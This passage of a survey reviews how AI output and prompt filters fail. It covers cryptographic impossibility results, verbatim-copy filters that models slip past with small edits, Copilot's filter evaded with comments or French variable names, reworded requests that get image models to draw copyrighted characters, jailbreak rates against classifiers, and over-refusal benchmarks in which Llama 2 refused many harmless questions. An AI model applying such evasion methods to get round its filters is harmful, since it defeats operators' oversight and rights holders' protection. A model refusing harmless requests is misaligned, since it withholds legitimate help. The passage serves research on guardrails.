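*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that filters are usually much smaller than the models they protect. Meta's filter model Llama Guard 4, for example, has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading chatbots. A larger filter would add delay and cost, and if it were as capable as the model, the operator might as well use the filter to answer the questions.

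The proof exploits this difference with a *time-lock puzzle*, a puzzle that is quick to make but takes a set amount of computation to solve. The best-known kind uses repeated squaring. The maker picks two primes p and q, multiplies them to get n, and chooses a starting number r. The solution is

r^(2^t) mod n,

the remainder after squaring r a total of t times and dividing by n. For a small example, take p = 7 and q = 11, so that n = 77, with r = 2 and t = 6. Someone who has only n must square six times, keeping the remainder at each step: 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16. The maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut. She computes (p − 1)(q − 1) = 60, notes that 2⁶ = 64 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and gets the answer from 2⁴ = 16.

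With very large primes and a large t, the shortcut is still fast while the long route takes about t steps. Cryptographers believe extra computers do not help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. Nobody has proved that a faster route is impossible, and the theorems assume there is none.

Informally, the theorem on prompt filters is that for any source of innocent prompts with enough variety, there exist a model M′ and a source of harmful prompts such that the harmful prompts work on M′, but no filter that runs significantly faster than M′ can tell them from the innocent ones. In the proof, an encrypted request and a puzzle that yields its key replace the random choices used to generate an ordinary-looking prompt. M′ has enough time to solve the puzzle, but the filter does not. Unlike the code in the four-string proof, this method does not require M′ and the user to share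 a secret.

The theorem on output filters applies even to filters that run longer than the model. For any model M, there are a model M′ and a measure of harm such that M′ gives harmful answers that no efficient filter can distinguish from M's answers. The measure of harm represents what eventually happens in the world, and evaluating it may take far more computation than either the model or the filter has.

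### How much depends on the constructed model

Both theorems are existence results, so they do not show that GPT-5 or any other deployed model behaves like M′, which Ball and colleagues built for the proof and whose behaviour they call contrived. The title of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) therefore goes beyond what the theorems prove.

Ball and colleagues reasonably reply that someone who builds a filter without access to a model's weights or design needs it to work on any model, so a single counterexample disproves the general guarantee. They add that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have later become real ones, and cite the theft of more than $60 million from an Ethereum contract in 2016. Their argument is strongest for an outside regulator who distrusts the developer, and weaker for a company that filters its own model and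 has no reason to think that anyone trained the model to look for puzzles in the wording of prompts.

*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), the published version, adds small tests in which many harmful prompts got past two real filters, but none of the tests used the construction from the proof. It also concludes that developers must spend at least as much on safety as on capability. This goes further than the theorem, which covers only filters that are much faster than the model and does not rule out one that uses, say, half the model's computation.

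The output theorem matters little for names and copied text. Ball and colleagues note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize. A program can check whether an answer contains a name or a page of a known book. Their example of a difficult case is a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients.

Their proposed remedy is to give the filter access to the model's internals. M′ has to decode the hidden request before it can answer, so a filter that read its internal computation could in principle find the request there. Some of OpenAI's classifiers already read activations. The theorems show that filters outside the model can fail, but they don't prove that filters reading its internals will succeed. Glukhov and colleagues left such filters out of their analysis because they expected these filters, like other trained classifiers, to make errors and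 have weaknesses of their own.

### What the theorems assume about the weights

None of these results can show whether a model has memorized a book or learned a fact. Glukhov and colleagues treat the model as something that turns prompts into strings and assume only that it follows instructions. The four-string proof holds whether the model learned the word "fig" in training or received it in the prompt. It would also hold for a retrained reference model that had never seen the forbidden material, as long as that model could still apply the rewriting.

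The prompt theorem also takes the model's knowledge as given. In its formal version, M′ responds to the disguised request almost exactly as an ordinary model M would respond to the plain one. So if M never learned what Ida Marrow published in 1987, a user who gets that question past the filter won't learn it from M′.

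## Experiments with filters on exact text

*Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes an output filter that blocks verbatim copying almost perfectly. With the filter in place, the model sometimes wrote the same passage with small changes. Much of the later work on copying filters starts from this result.

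### Checking every token

The simplest way to stop a model from copying its training data is to compare each finished answer with that data and run the model again if they match. Ippolito and colleagues call this retroactive censoring and see two problems with it. A model that assigns very high probability to a memorized passage may produce it on every run, so the user gets nothing. An answer that copies for a while and then diverges from the original doesn't match as a whole, so the copied part gets through.

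Their own filter, MemFree decoding, works while the model is writing. It checks n-grams, which are runs of n tokens, and the experiments used n = 10. Each step goes like this:

1. The model gives a probability to every token that could come next.
2. The filter takes the last nine tokens of the text and adds the likeliest candidate, which makes a 10-gram.
3. If that 10-gram occurs in the training data, the filter sets the candidate's probability to zero and tries the next likeliest.
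4. The program adds the first candidate that passes, and the cycle repeats.

The filter sits between the model f_θ and the sampling procedure g, and edits the probabilities after the model has computed them.

### Storing the training data in a Bloom filter

The training data here was the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text. Searching all of it at every token would be too slow, so Ippolito and colleagues put its 10-grams in a Bloom filter, a compact structure that records which items it has received without storing them.

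A Bloom filter is a long row of bits, all 0 at first. To add a 10-gram, the program runs it through seven hash functions. Each one turns the text into a position in the row, and the program sets the bit there to 1. To look up a 10-gram, the program computes the same seven positions. If any of those bits is 0, the program never added that 10-gram, because adding it would have set all seven bits to 1 and nothing resets them. The filter therefore never misses a 10-gram it holds. But if other 10-grams have set all seven bits for one that was never added, the filter gives a false alarm.

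A larger filter gives fewer false alarms. To hold N items with a false-alarm rate of p, a filter needs −N ln(p) / (ln 2)² bits. At the 1% rate used in these experiments, it needs about 9.6 bits for each 10-gram, however long the words are. A filter of the Pile's repeated 10-grams took 1.6 gigabytes, while one holding every 10-gram would have needed 40.5 gigabytes.

Leaving out rare 10-grams is a sensible way to keep the filter small, because models mostly memorize text that recurs, but the filter can then miss some copied passages. The filter in the experiments held only 10-grams that occur at least ten times in the Pile. The largest model tested, the six-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, copied more than 12,000 passages exactly without the filter and four with it. All four occurred fewer than ten times.

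### One changed word

Suppose the training data contain this sentence from *The Salt Clerk*, the invented novel by Ida Marrow:

> The clerk weighed the salt twice and wrote nothing.

Suppose also that the filter checks runs of five words, to keep the example short. The model has memorized the sentence. It writes "The clerk weighed the" and is about to add "salt", but the filter finds those five words in the training data and rules "salt" out. The model's second choice is "sacks", and it carries on:

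> The clerk weighed the sacks twice and wrote nothing.

The sentence contains five runs of five words, and the fifth word belongs to all of them, so changing that word breaks every match. The filter does not intervene again, and the reader gets eight of the nine original words. In a longer passage, one change in every ten tokens is enough to get past a 10-gram filter.

In the experiments, most 50-token continuations needed fewer than five changes to pass the filter. Ippolito and colleagues found misspellings, altered punctuation and spacing, and substitutions such as "&" for "and". These changes occur because the filter removes the most likely token and the model continues the memorized passage from the next most likely one. The paper describes the models as "cheating" the filter, though this mechanism doesn't require any intention.

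MemFree made most of the heavily copied passages less similar to their originals. The close copies that remained are good evidence that the weights store those passages, because a model must have a long passage stored to resume it after a forced wrong word.

### Copilot and the French variable names

GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, already had a similar filter. According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), the company began letting users block suggestions that match public code for 150 or more characters, ignoring whitespace, in June 2022.

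Ippolito and colleagues switched the option on and asked for a well-known function from the video game Quake, which quickly approximates an inverse square root. Copilot stopped without completing the function when given its usual opening. When the researchers began the prompt with Python's comment mark, Copilot wrote the entire function as comments. When they translated the variable names into French, it wrote the function with French names. Spanish names and names with an underscore in front also worked.

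Those prompts deliberately changed the style, but ordinary ones could also get past the filter. When given the start of some widely copied text, Copilot sometimes continued it with different capitals, a small error or different spacing. Different spacing should not have worked, because the filter was supposed to ignore it. Ippolito and colleagues suspect that Copilot had replaced tabs with spaces.

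Ippolito and colleagues also tested whether GPT-3 and Google's PaLM could continue memorized text in an altered style, which would get it past a filter on exact text. Given the openings of 100 famous speeches, the original GPT-3 closely continued 20. It continued 14 when the openings were in lower case, one when every space was doubled, and none when they were in capitals. This ability was quite uneven in 2022, and the researchers expected the problem to grow as models improved.

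A filter can easily handle differences in capitals and spacing by standardizing both before it compares text. Synonyms and translated names are harder because someone has to anticipate which changes leave a passage essentially the same.

### How close is a copy?

To count near-copies, one has to decide how near is near enough. Ippolito and colleagues used BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how many of a text's single words, pairs, triples and four-word runs also occur in a reference text. In the sentence about the sacks, the original contains 8 of the 9 words, 6 of the 8 pairs, 4 of the 7 triples and 2 of the 6 four-word runs. BLEU multiplies these fractions and takes the fourth root, which gives about 0.60. (It also penalizes texts that are too short.)

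A continuation counted as approximately memorized if it scored above 0.75. By that standard, models without a filter had memorized up to twice as many passages as an exact comparison found. In the worst case, an exact filter would have missed about half of the memorized passages.

Ippolito and colleagues caution that the threshold may both overcount and undercount copying, and that a human judge might not regard every case as copying. In their appendix, however, they report that every example they inspected above 0.75 was unambiguous copying, as were some below it.

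When a filter forces small edits, the 0.75 cutoff seems more likely to undercount copies than to overcount them. The sentence about the sacks scores well below 0.75, though most readers would call it a copy. A long text with every tenth word changed scores about 0.74, which is also below the cutoff.

Other measures also undercount memorization. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) allowed up to five edits and still missed some clearly memorized passages, because differences in punctuation and formatting used up those edits. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) found approximate memorization about 24 times as common as exact memorization, on average, in models that memorized less overall than their predecessors. That figure is not directly comparable with the twofold rise, but exact matching gave much too low a count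 in both cases.

A loose standard can also mislead by counting matches that don't reflect memorization. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) points out that a model may produce a five-word match containing "Frodo" simply because the prompt mentioned Frodo. An exact match of 200 words from a single answer is very unlikely to arise that way.

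### Copilot's matching feature now

GitHub now compares each suggestion, together with the code around it, against an index of all public repositories on its site, again using stretches of about 150 characters. Typically, less than 1% of suggestions match. Users can block matches or allow them. If they allow them, Copilot can show where the code appears and under what licence. GitHub (2023) first offered this feature as a private test. GitHub also supplies the matching service to other developers through Microsoft's Azure.

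GitHub says Copilot's block mode hides a suggestion if there is "a match, or a near match". Its 2022 description also mentioned near matches, yet the version with French variable names got through, so the current wording isn't evidence that GitHub has fixed the problem. Ippolito and colleagues sent their paper to GitHub and OpenAI before submitting it, and the filter may have changed since, so their examples can't show what it would catch now.

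GitHub refreshes the index every few months, and the index may omit code from repositories deleted before the last refresh. If a model memorized that code in training, Copilot could reproduce it without finding a match.

Block mode also doesn't cover all of Copilot. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026) says that the agent, which works independently in the background, highlights matching code in its logs rather than blocking it, even when the user has chosen to block matches. GitHub's *Application card* gives similar warnings about Copilot's command-line tool and about Spark, which builds whole applications and provides no link to the original code. As programmers hand more work to agents, the block applies to a smaller share of what Copilot writes.

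OpenAI seems to have used a comparable filter. *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* (2024) asked OpenAI's models to repeat certain *New York Times* articles and found that the answers were slow and the text did not reach the user. The study calls such a filter "an implicit admission" that the model produces copies, but that doesn't follow from this test, because the user supplied the article. A model that was never trained on the article could repeat it and trigger the filter, so the test shows only which texts OpenAI had chosen to block.

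### Near-duplicates in the training data

MemFree's smaller Bloom filter relies on the assumption that models mainly memorize text that recurs word for word. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, tested that assumption on four small models. They added artificial 100-token passages and altered copies of them to the training data, then measured how much each altered copy strengthened the model's memory of the original. A copy with ten tokens replaced had at least 0.6 times the effect of an exact copy. A copy with half its tokens replaced still had between 0.13 and 0.19 times the effect.

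Shared wording mattered far more than shared meaning. Altered copies that kept the original's meaning were only slightly more effective than copies that did not.

Near-duplicates are also common in real training data. In SlimPajama, a collection whose makers had already removed duplicate documents, a passage with 1,000 exact copies had on average 3,000 near-duplicates that differed in about a tenth of their tokens. *Mosaic Memory* (2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers, found that almost 30% of repeated sequences in the Pile had a near-duplicate with at most four tokens changed.

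A model could therefore memorize a passage from many slightly different versions, even if some of the passage's 10-grams recur too rarely to be in MemFree's filter. This was probably rare in the original experiment's sample, where only four exact copies got through. Still, the possibility is a reason to store every 10-gram of an important text.

### Rewriting, steering and guarantees

*Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) kept the Bloom filter but changed what happens after a match. Its system, BloomScrub, lets the model finish its answer, finds the copied stretches and has a second model rewrite the answer without them. It repeats the search and rewrite several times if necessary, and can refuse to answer if a long quotation remains.

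Zhang and colleagues tested BloomScrub on a Llama model that they had fine-tuned on 28,000 *New York Times* articles. About a fifth of the model's unfiltered answers contained a quotation longer than 100 characters, and almost none did after BloomScrub rewrote them. When refusals were also allowed, no answer contained a quotation longer than 50 characters. MemFree also shortened the copied stretches considerably, but its answers stayed close to the source. In one, it changed "forecasted" to "forecast" and added a space, leaving most of the text unchanged. BloomScrub moves further from the original because it rewrites the whole answer. Its guarantee covers only exact quotation, and Zhang and colleagues leave paraphrase as an open problem.

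Other methods steer the model away from protected text without looking for matches. Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *CopyShield*, trained a Llama model on five classic novels until it had memorized parts of them, then compared three defences. One, contrastive decoding, trains a small model to overpredict the novels' wording and subtracts its scores from the main model's at each token. This reduced literal copying by only 23 to 27%. A defence that read the model's activations did much better. Only one of its 200 answers to plot questions was suspiciously close to the text, largely because it refused 84% of the questions.

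A third approach, anchored decoding, aims for a mathematical guarantee. It combines a strong model that may have memorized protected works with a safe model trained without them, and limits how far the output can depart from what the safe model would write. Vijayavallabh (2026), in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, examined what that limit guarantees. If the safe model would write a passage with probability p, the passage's *surprisal* is −ln p. A limit at or above the surprisal doesn't rule out the passage.

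For a typical protected passage of 50 tokens, the surprisal was about 160. The method's developers chose a setting that allows 3 units per token, or 600 for a 200-token answer, so the guarantee doesn't rule out copying that passage, though the system won't necessarily copy it.

Vijayavallabh's alternative takes n answers from the safe model and gives the user one of them, which makes any text at most n times as likely as it would be in a single answer. With n = 64, the probability of that typical passage is still below 10⁻⁶⁷. The protection comes from using a model that lacks the text, and the drawback is that the user never gets an answer from the stronger model.

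### The case for exact filters

Ippolito and colleagues describe filters on exact text as necessary but insufficient, and their results support both claims. Most people who receive copied text from a model did not ask for it and do not try to disguise it. An exact filter stops most of this accidental copying with very little computation. Ten thousand Bloom filter lookups took about 50 milliseconds on one processor core. An operator can also add a newly disputed work to the list without retraining the model.

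Vijayavallabh found that a MemFree blocklist of particular works cut a model's recall of them from 0.4192 to 0.0201 and did not react to any of 850 ordinary prompts. Zhang and colleagues found that MemFree's answers stay close to the source, so this result is better than one would expect. The difference may be partly due to how each study measured copying. The blocklist protects only the works listed on it.

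Listing an entire training set causes more false alarms. Ippolito and colleagues checked the model answers for standard language tasks and found that 86.8% of the summaries of scientific papers contained at least one 10-gram that their filter would block. Most of these were probably chance errors. At a rate of 1% per 10-gram, a text with 200 of them has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Others were real matches that nobody would want to block, such as the full name of an Act of Congress. A false alarm usually results only in an awkward word, because MemFree replaces a token and lets the answer continue.

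*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues that for mostly factual works only exact or nearly exact copying infringes, whereas protection for a novel extends well beyond its wording. A filter on exact text is therefore better suited to preventing infringement of a technical manual than of a novel such as *The Salt Clerk*.

Leaving the model's knowledge in place can be an advantage for copyright, but it is a failure for private information. Zhang and colleagues list retained knowledge among the merits of their system, since facts are generally free for anyone to use, and their filtered model answered questions about the news articles almost as well as the unfiltered one. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) cites evidence that the amount of text a model has memorized word for word does not necessarily predict what people can learn from it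 by asking plain questions. Even if a filter contained every 10-gram of a woman's medical record, the model could still give her diagnosis in different words.

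## Reworded requests to image generators and chatbots

Paraphrase is a bigger problem for image generators than for text models. A cartoon character can appear in any pose, size or setting, so a filter cannot just compare a new picture with a stored one. Researchers have therefore tested image guardrails by asking for the same character in different words. They have also tested chatbots with harmless requests that contain an alarming word.

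### Fifty characters without their names

He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, chose 50 popular characters, including Mario, Batman, Elsa and Pikachu, from 18 studios and subsidiaries in several countries. They asked image models for each character and scored the pictures in two ways.

The first score, DETECT, is the number of characters out of 50 that appear recognizably in the pictures. The researchers used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, to judge whether each picture contained any copyrighted character. They didn't tell it which character they had requested, because it made more mistakes when they did. On 200 pictures that six of the researchers also judged, GPT-4V matched their majority verdict 82.5% of the time, so a difference of one or two characters between methods means little.

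A system could get a perfect DETECT score of zero by refusing every request or drawing random shapes. The second score, CONS, measures whether the user still gets roughly what they wanted. For Mickey Mouse, another model estimates the probability that the answer to "Does this figure show a cartoon mouse?" is yes. CONS averages these probabilities over all 50 characters. Requests by name scored about 0.74. When the researchers replaced three letters in each name, the image generator drew only one of the characters and CONS fell to 0.33.

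Most of the tests used Playground v2.5, an open model that the researchers ran themselves. It drew about 60% of the characters when asked for them by name, and about 48% from 60-word descriptions that omitted the name. The prompt "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Mario.

He and colleagues found such words by counting which ones appeared most often with a character's name in LAION, a huge collection of captioned images that developers use for training. Prompts with five of these words per character produced images of about 20 of the 50 characters, nearly as many as full descriptions did.

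The two-word result is better evidence of what the model's weights contain than the result with descriptions. A sixty-word description may specify Mario's cap, moustache and overalls so completely that a model could draw him without having learned what he looks like. The prompt "videogame, plumber" includes none of these details, so they must have come from the model.

An image generator can produce a recognizable character without copying a particular picture from a studio. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows recognizable pictures of Spider-Man and Mickey Mouse from a model trained only on photographs under Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse them.

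OpenAI's DALL·E 3 refused requests that named a character, but it drew several of these characters when the request described them instead. He et al. give examples of this but no rate. The name triggered the guardrail, as "David Mayer" did in ChatGPT, and the description was enough for the model to draw the character.

### Rewriting the request

DALL·E also used *prompt rewriting*, in which a language model expands the user's request before the image model receives it. He and colleagues simulated this with GPT-4, using instructions that people had extracted from OpenAI's system. The instructions were to replace a copyrighted character with a different, specific one, for example by changing the colours or hairstyle.

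GPT-4 did not always change the prompt enough to keep the character out of the image. Its new prompt for Mario left out the name but asked for a middle-aged Italian man from a classic video game with a red shirt, blue overalls, a bushy moustache and a red cap. Across all 50 characters, rewriting reduced the number that appeared from about 30 to 14. The rewritten prompts that still produced the character contained more words associated with the character in LAION's captions than those that did not.

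The researchers then added *negative prompts*, which list what the picture should not show. Most image generators of this kind are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. At each step, the program runs the model once with the wanted prompt P₊ and once with the negative prompt P₋, then combines the two predictions E:

E = ω E(P₊) + (1 − ω) E(P₋)

The weight ω is usually well above 1. Suppose ω is 7.5 and, for one value in the picture, the model predicts 0.4 with the wanted prompt and 0.3 with the negative prompt. The combined prediction is 7.5 × 0.4 − 6.5 × 0.3 = 1.05. The formula exaggerates the difference between the two predictions, which pushes the picture away from what the negative prompt describes.

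Here are the DETECT scores for Playground v2.5, averaged over three runs:

| Negative prompt | User asks by name | GPT-4 rewrites the request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 14.3 |
| "Copyrighted character" | 30.3 | 17.3 |
| The character's name | 23.7 | 7.7 |
| The name and ten associated keywords | 20.7 | 4.3 |

The phrase "copyrighted character" did not help, presumably because legal status has no specific visual appearance. Combining rewriting with the name and the keywords worked well, and CONS rose slightly, from 0.75 to 0.81. Three other image models also ended with fewer than five characters out of 50. VideoFusion, the only video model in the study, still produced about 11.

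A negative prompt works only if the system knows which character to avoid. This is easy when the user types "Mario", but a description must first be matched to a character. Luxi He and colleagues tested a language model as a detector on 200 descriptions of characters and 200 ordinary prompts. It caught 93.7% of the descriptions and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the ordinary prompts. That false alarm rate would be too high for a filter that blocks requests, but it may be tolerable for negative prompts, since the user still gets a picture.

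Negative prompts also depend on the capability they are meant to suppress, because the model has to predict what a picture of Mario would look like before it can steer away from one. Anyone who runs an open model can leave the negative prompt out.

### The same characters on other models

The reinsurer Munich RE repeated the experiment with human judges in *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (Sarna, Li and von Gablenz, 2025). The study used the same 50 characters on three models and added instructions such as a request for "an entirely original creation" with different colours and clothing.

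On the older Stable Diffusion 2, that instruction reduced the rate of infringing pictures by 85%, even though the prompt still named the character. It reduced the rate by only 8% on Stable Diffusion 3 and about 10% on PixArt. Sarna and colleagues suggest that larger models may memorize more, which would make named characters harder to avoid through instructions alone.

Combining all the methods eliminated infringing pictures on Stable Diffusion 2 but not on the other two models. PixArt still drew Groot, the tree-like Marvel character, under each of the three strategies for which the study shows samples. The researchers tried several versions of their instructions and kept those that scored best, so these instructions might do worse on new characters.

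An operator can also inspect the finished picture. *CopyJudge* (2025) describes a loop that compares the picture with the protected original, rewrites the prompt if they are too similar, and tries again until the similarity falls below a threshold or the attempts run out. The comparison doesn't depend on how the user worded the request, but the operator needs the right original and a judge that can recognize a copy.

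Automated judges have tended to flag too many images as copies. *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (2025) tested seven models that can interpret images. They generally caught more than 80% of the copies, but over 40% of the images they flagged were false alarms.

### Fourteen image models in March 2026

The largest recent test comes from Sony AI, whose parent company owns many characters. In *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) sent 14 models 1,809 prompts covering 201 fictional characters, celebrities and company logos. Some prompts gave the name, and others gave only a description or a list of visual keywords.

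On average across the models, about 50% of the prompts with names produced something recognizable, compared with 27 to 28% of those without. The models refused only 7 to 8% of the prompts without names. The three open-weight models refused nothing, while the other 11 refused from about 1% of prompts (Stability AI's models) to about 50% (Amazon's Titan Image G2).

The three strictest image generators, two from Amazon and one from Runway, refused about 80% of prompts with names, two to five times their rate for prompts without them. Nearly all the named prompts they accepted asked for logos. Leaving out the name made little difference to how often these three produced something recognizable, because they refused fewer descriptions but the descriptions they accepted were less likely to produce the character.

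The absolute rates are rough because Hoag and colleagues used an image-reading model as the judge, and in a separate test it judged only 67.7% of 14,809 images correctly. Always answering "no" would have been correct for 53.5% of them. The model tended to report a character, celebrity or logo when there was none, so the true rates may be lower.

A small language model wrote the descriptions, so their quality also varied. One gave Wonder Woman golden hair, while her keyword list gave her black hair. Descriptions of celebrities were often too generic to identify anyone, which may partly explain why celebrities appeared least often. Better descriptions might have produced more matches.

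The services returned only a general content moderation error, so Hoag and colleagues could not tell whether a name had matched a blocklist, a classifier had rejected the prompt, or another classifier had rejected the finished picture. They suspect that the strictest services combine several of these checks.

### Video tools and their promises

OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator with its own app, at the end of September 2025. At first, rights holders had to opt out to keep people from generating their characters. Cartoon Brew reports that the app quickly filled with clips of characters from *South Park*, *SpongeBob SquarePants* and other shows. On October 3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give rights holders more control through a system closer to opt-in. He also warned that some unwanted material might still get through, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To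 Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2*.

Sora 2's new guardrails soon missed material they were meant to block and blocked material they should have allowed. 404 Media found that Sora 2 refused a request that named a Nintendo game but recreated the game accurately when the reporter reworded the request. In 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails*, a reporter asked for Dracula in Paris and received a warning about "similarity to third-party content". Sora 2 also refused requests for Steamboat Willie, the original Mickey Mouse, who is in the public domain.

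OpenAI restricted some depictions of real people only after complaints. Michigan Public (2025) reported that about three weeks after the launch, the company blocked videos of Martin Luther King Jr. because his estate had objected to offensive deepfakes. OpenAI said it was strengthening its guardrails for historical figures.

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, went through a similar sequence in 2026. Hollywood protested its Seedance 2.0 model in February, when a generated clip of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt circulated widely. ByteDance replied that it was strengthening its safeguards against unauthorized use of characters and likenesses, according to TheWrap's *ByteDance Is Hollywood’s Latest AI Boogeyman*.

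In August, after releasing Seedance 2.5, ByteDance signed an agreement with the Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios. MLex's *ByteDance, US MPA agree AI safeguards to protect film, TV intellectual property* (2026) reports that the agreement covers models offered through TikTok, CapCut and other services. PetaPixel's *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights* (2026) reports that the association's head, Charles Rivkin, credited ByteDance with "meaningful guardrails" but also spoke of work to "further fortify" them.

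WorldPing's *After Chaos Of Cruise Vs Pitt AI Deepfakes* summarizes a report that month in the trade publication Deadline that Seedance 2.5 was blocking attempts to copy Hollywood characters. Sora 2 did worse in its first weeks, but the Seedance result is hard to compare with the figures for image models without a failure rate.

Users can also request a character by uploading images or video of it instead of describing it. ByteDance's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) announced that Seedance 2.5 accepts up to 30 images and 10 video clips as references for a new video. A filter that checks the written prompt for names can't recognize a character in an uploaded picture. *Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos* (2026) notes that researchers have studied this method much less than the copying of training images. Videos made this way are also weaker evidence of what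 the model's weights contain, because the user supplied the character's appearance.

### Harmless questions with alarming words

A chatbot that has learned to avoid dangerous subjects may react to a word rather than to the request. Someone who asks how to "kill" a Python process wants to stop a program, but requests about murder use the same verb.

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built *XSTest* to measure such false alarms. It contains 250 harmless questions, 25 of each of ten types. Some use words with two meanings or figurative language, while others ask for definitions or ask about historical events. Another 200 questions use similar wording to ask for something a model should refuse, so that a model can't get a perfect score by answering everything.

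With its standard system prompt, Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Without it, the model fully refused 14%. The weights were the same in both tests, so the system prompt caused much of the excess caution. The remaining refusals came from the model's training, which Röttger and colleagues think probably made it too sensitive to particular words.

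*XSTest* has 25 questions of each type, few enough for people to check by hand but also few enough for developers to train against. For *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) used language models to turn harmful requests into about 80,000 harmless ones that still sound suspicious, and other language models to check the results. Some of those prompts may not be as harmless as their labels suggest.

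Cui and colleagues found that models that refused more harmful requests usually refused more harmless ones too. The rank correlation was close to 0.9, where 1 means identical rankings. Much of the apparent difference in safety between models could therefore come from how readily they refuse anything that sounds dangerous. Setting the classifier's threshold in the Ida Marrow example involves the same trade-off.

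*FalseReject* (2025) presents 16,000 suspicious-sounding but harmless questions in 44 categories, with answers that reason about the context. Fine-tuning models on them substantially reduced needless refusals without making the models less safe overall. Training can therefore teach a model to consider more of a request than its suspicious words, although success on known examples doesn't show that the model will handle new ones.

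Models that rely on trained refusals also often miss disguised requests. In a test by the AI company Anthropic, a model failed to refuse 86% of 10,000 machine-generated requests that reworded or otherwise disguised forbidden questions.

### Classifiers trained on meaning

Anthropic ran that test to evaluate a different guardrail, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The developers first write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifiers should allow and forbid. A language model then generates thousands of example questions and answers for each category. The developers translate these examples and change their style to add variety, then use them to train one classifier for prompts and another for answers.

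If every forbidden training example contained the same word, a classifier could learn to look for that word and would be little better than a blocklist. When some harmless examples contain the word and some forbidden ones avoid it, the classifier has to use other features of the text.

The classifiers cut the success rate of the 10,000 disguised requests from 86% to 4.4%. On a sample of ordinary traffic, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal for every 260 conversations. Running the system required 23.7% more computation. An earlier prototype withstood thousands of hours of attempts to defeat it but refused too many harmless questions to be practical.

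People who can see what works and try again test a guardrail harder than a fixed set of prompts does. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a public demonstration of its classifiers in which participants had to get forbidden answers to eight levels of questions. Four completed all eight within about a week. Hundreds of others did not, so the classifiers made success much harder, but new ways of asking could still defeat them.

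*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes Anthropic's next version. It evaluates each answer in the context of the conversation, because an answer that looks harmless alone may mean something different there. This addresses part of the problem in the four-string proof, where the filter received only the answer. A first check that uses little compute examines all traffic, and a second check that uses more compute examines only suspicious traffic. The system also uses probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activations. It refused 0.05% of ordinary requests.

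OpenAI has published a comparable figure for a monitor on its o3 and o4-mini models. The monitor uses a reasoning model to judge conversations about biological threats. Testers spent about a thousand hours trying to get unsafe answers and flagged 309 conversations. In a simulation, the monitor blocked all but four of them, or 98.7%. OpenAI cautioned that the simulation didn't account for people who reword a request after the monitor blocks it.

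Even with a very low false-alarm rate, most blocked requests can be harmless. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 20 of them harmful. A classifier that catches all 20 and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the others will block about 520, of which 500 are harmless. An operator who reported 520 blocked attempts at misuse would overstate the true number by a factor of 26.

These classifiers depend less on wording, but they learn to recognize forbidden meanings from examples and can still fail on wordings that differ too much from those examples. Probes may be less sensitive to the user's choice of words, but they also learn from a limited set of examples.

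Repeated attempts also make a small failure rate matter more. If each new wording had an independent 4.4% chance of getting through, at least one of 16 attempts would succeed about half the time (1 − 0.956¹⁶ ≈ 0.51). Real attempts are not independent, because a classifier that flags one version will often flag the next, and an operator can suspend an account after several blocked requests.

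## Memorized books in models trained to refuse

Tests with reworded requests show how often a guardrail fails, but they give only a rough idea of what the model has stored. Books allow a more exact check, because if a model reproduces several hundred words of a novel word for word, that text was almost certainly in its training data and is now in its weights. Researchers have recovered large parts of some novels, and nearly all of a few, from models that normally refuse to copy them.

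### How long a match has to be

The standard test uses a passage of 100 tokens that was probably in the training data. Researchers give the model the first 50 tokens and check whether it continues with the other 50, about 37 words. The length makes the test convincing. If someone who had never read a novel had an even chance of guessing each next word, which is generous, the chance of guessing five words in a row would be 1 in 32, and the chance of guessing 37 would be about 1 in 137 billion.

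The prompt must not supply the answer either, as it did when researchers asked OpenAI's models to repeat newspaper articles.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) ran more than 3,000 experiments on 200 books and 14 models. By their measure, most of the models had not memorized most of the books, even in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few books completely, including *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Given the novel's first few words, it reproduced almost the entire text.

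Exact matching can miss memorized text. In one example from *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, a model had no measurable chance of producing a passage exactly, but an 86% chance of producing it with at most five edits.

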